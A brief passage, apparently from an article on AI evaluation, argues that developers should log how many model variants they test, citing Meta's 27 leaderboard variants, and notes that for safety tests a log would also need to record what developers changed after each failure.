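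Logging every attempt lets other people allow for retries, though it doesn't reduce their number. Outsiders know about Meta's 27 variants only because researchers collected comparisons from the site and worked out which company each anonymous model belonged to. In an example that Yang and Chen give, a lead could survive 17 hidden variants with a correlation of at least 0.56, but not 27. Readers could trust that lead if they knew the developer had tried ten variants, but not if they knew it had tried 27. For safety tests, a log would also need to record what the developers changed after each failure, because a count alone doesn't show whether the attempts were independent. There is little evidence so far on whether keeping such a log makes developers more careful about retrying.
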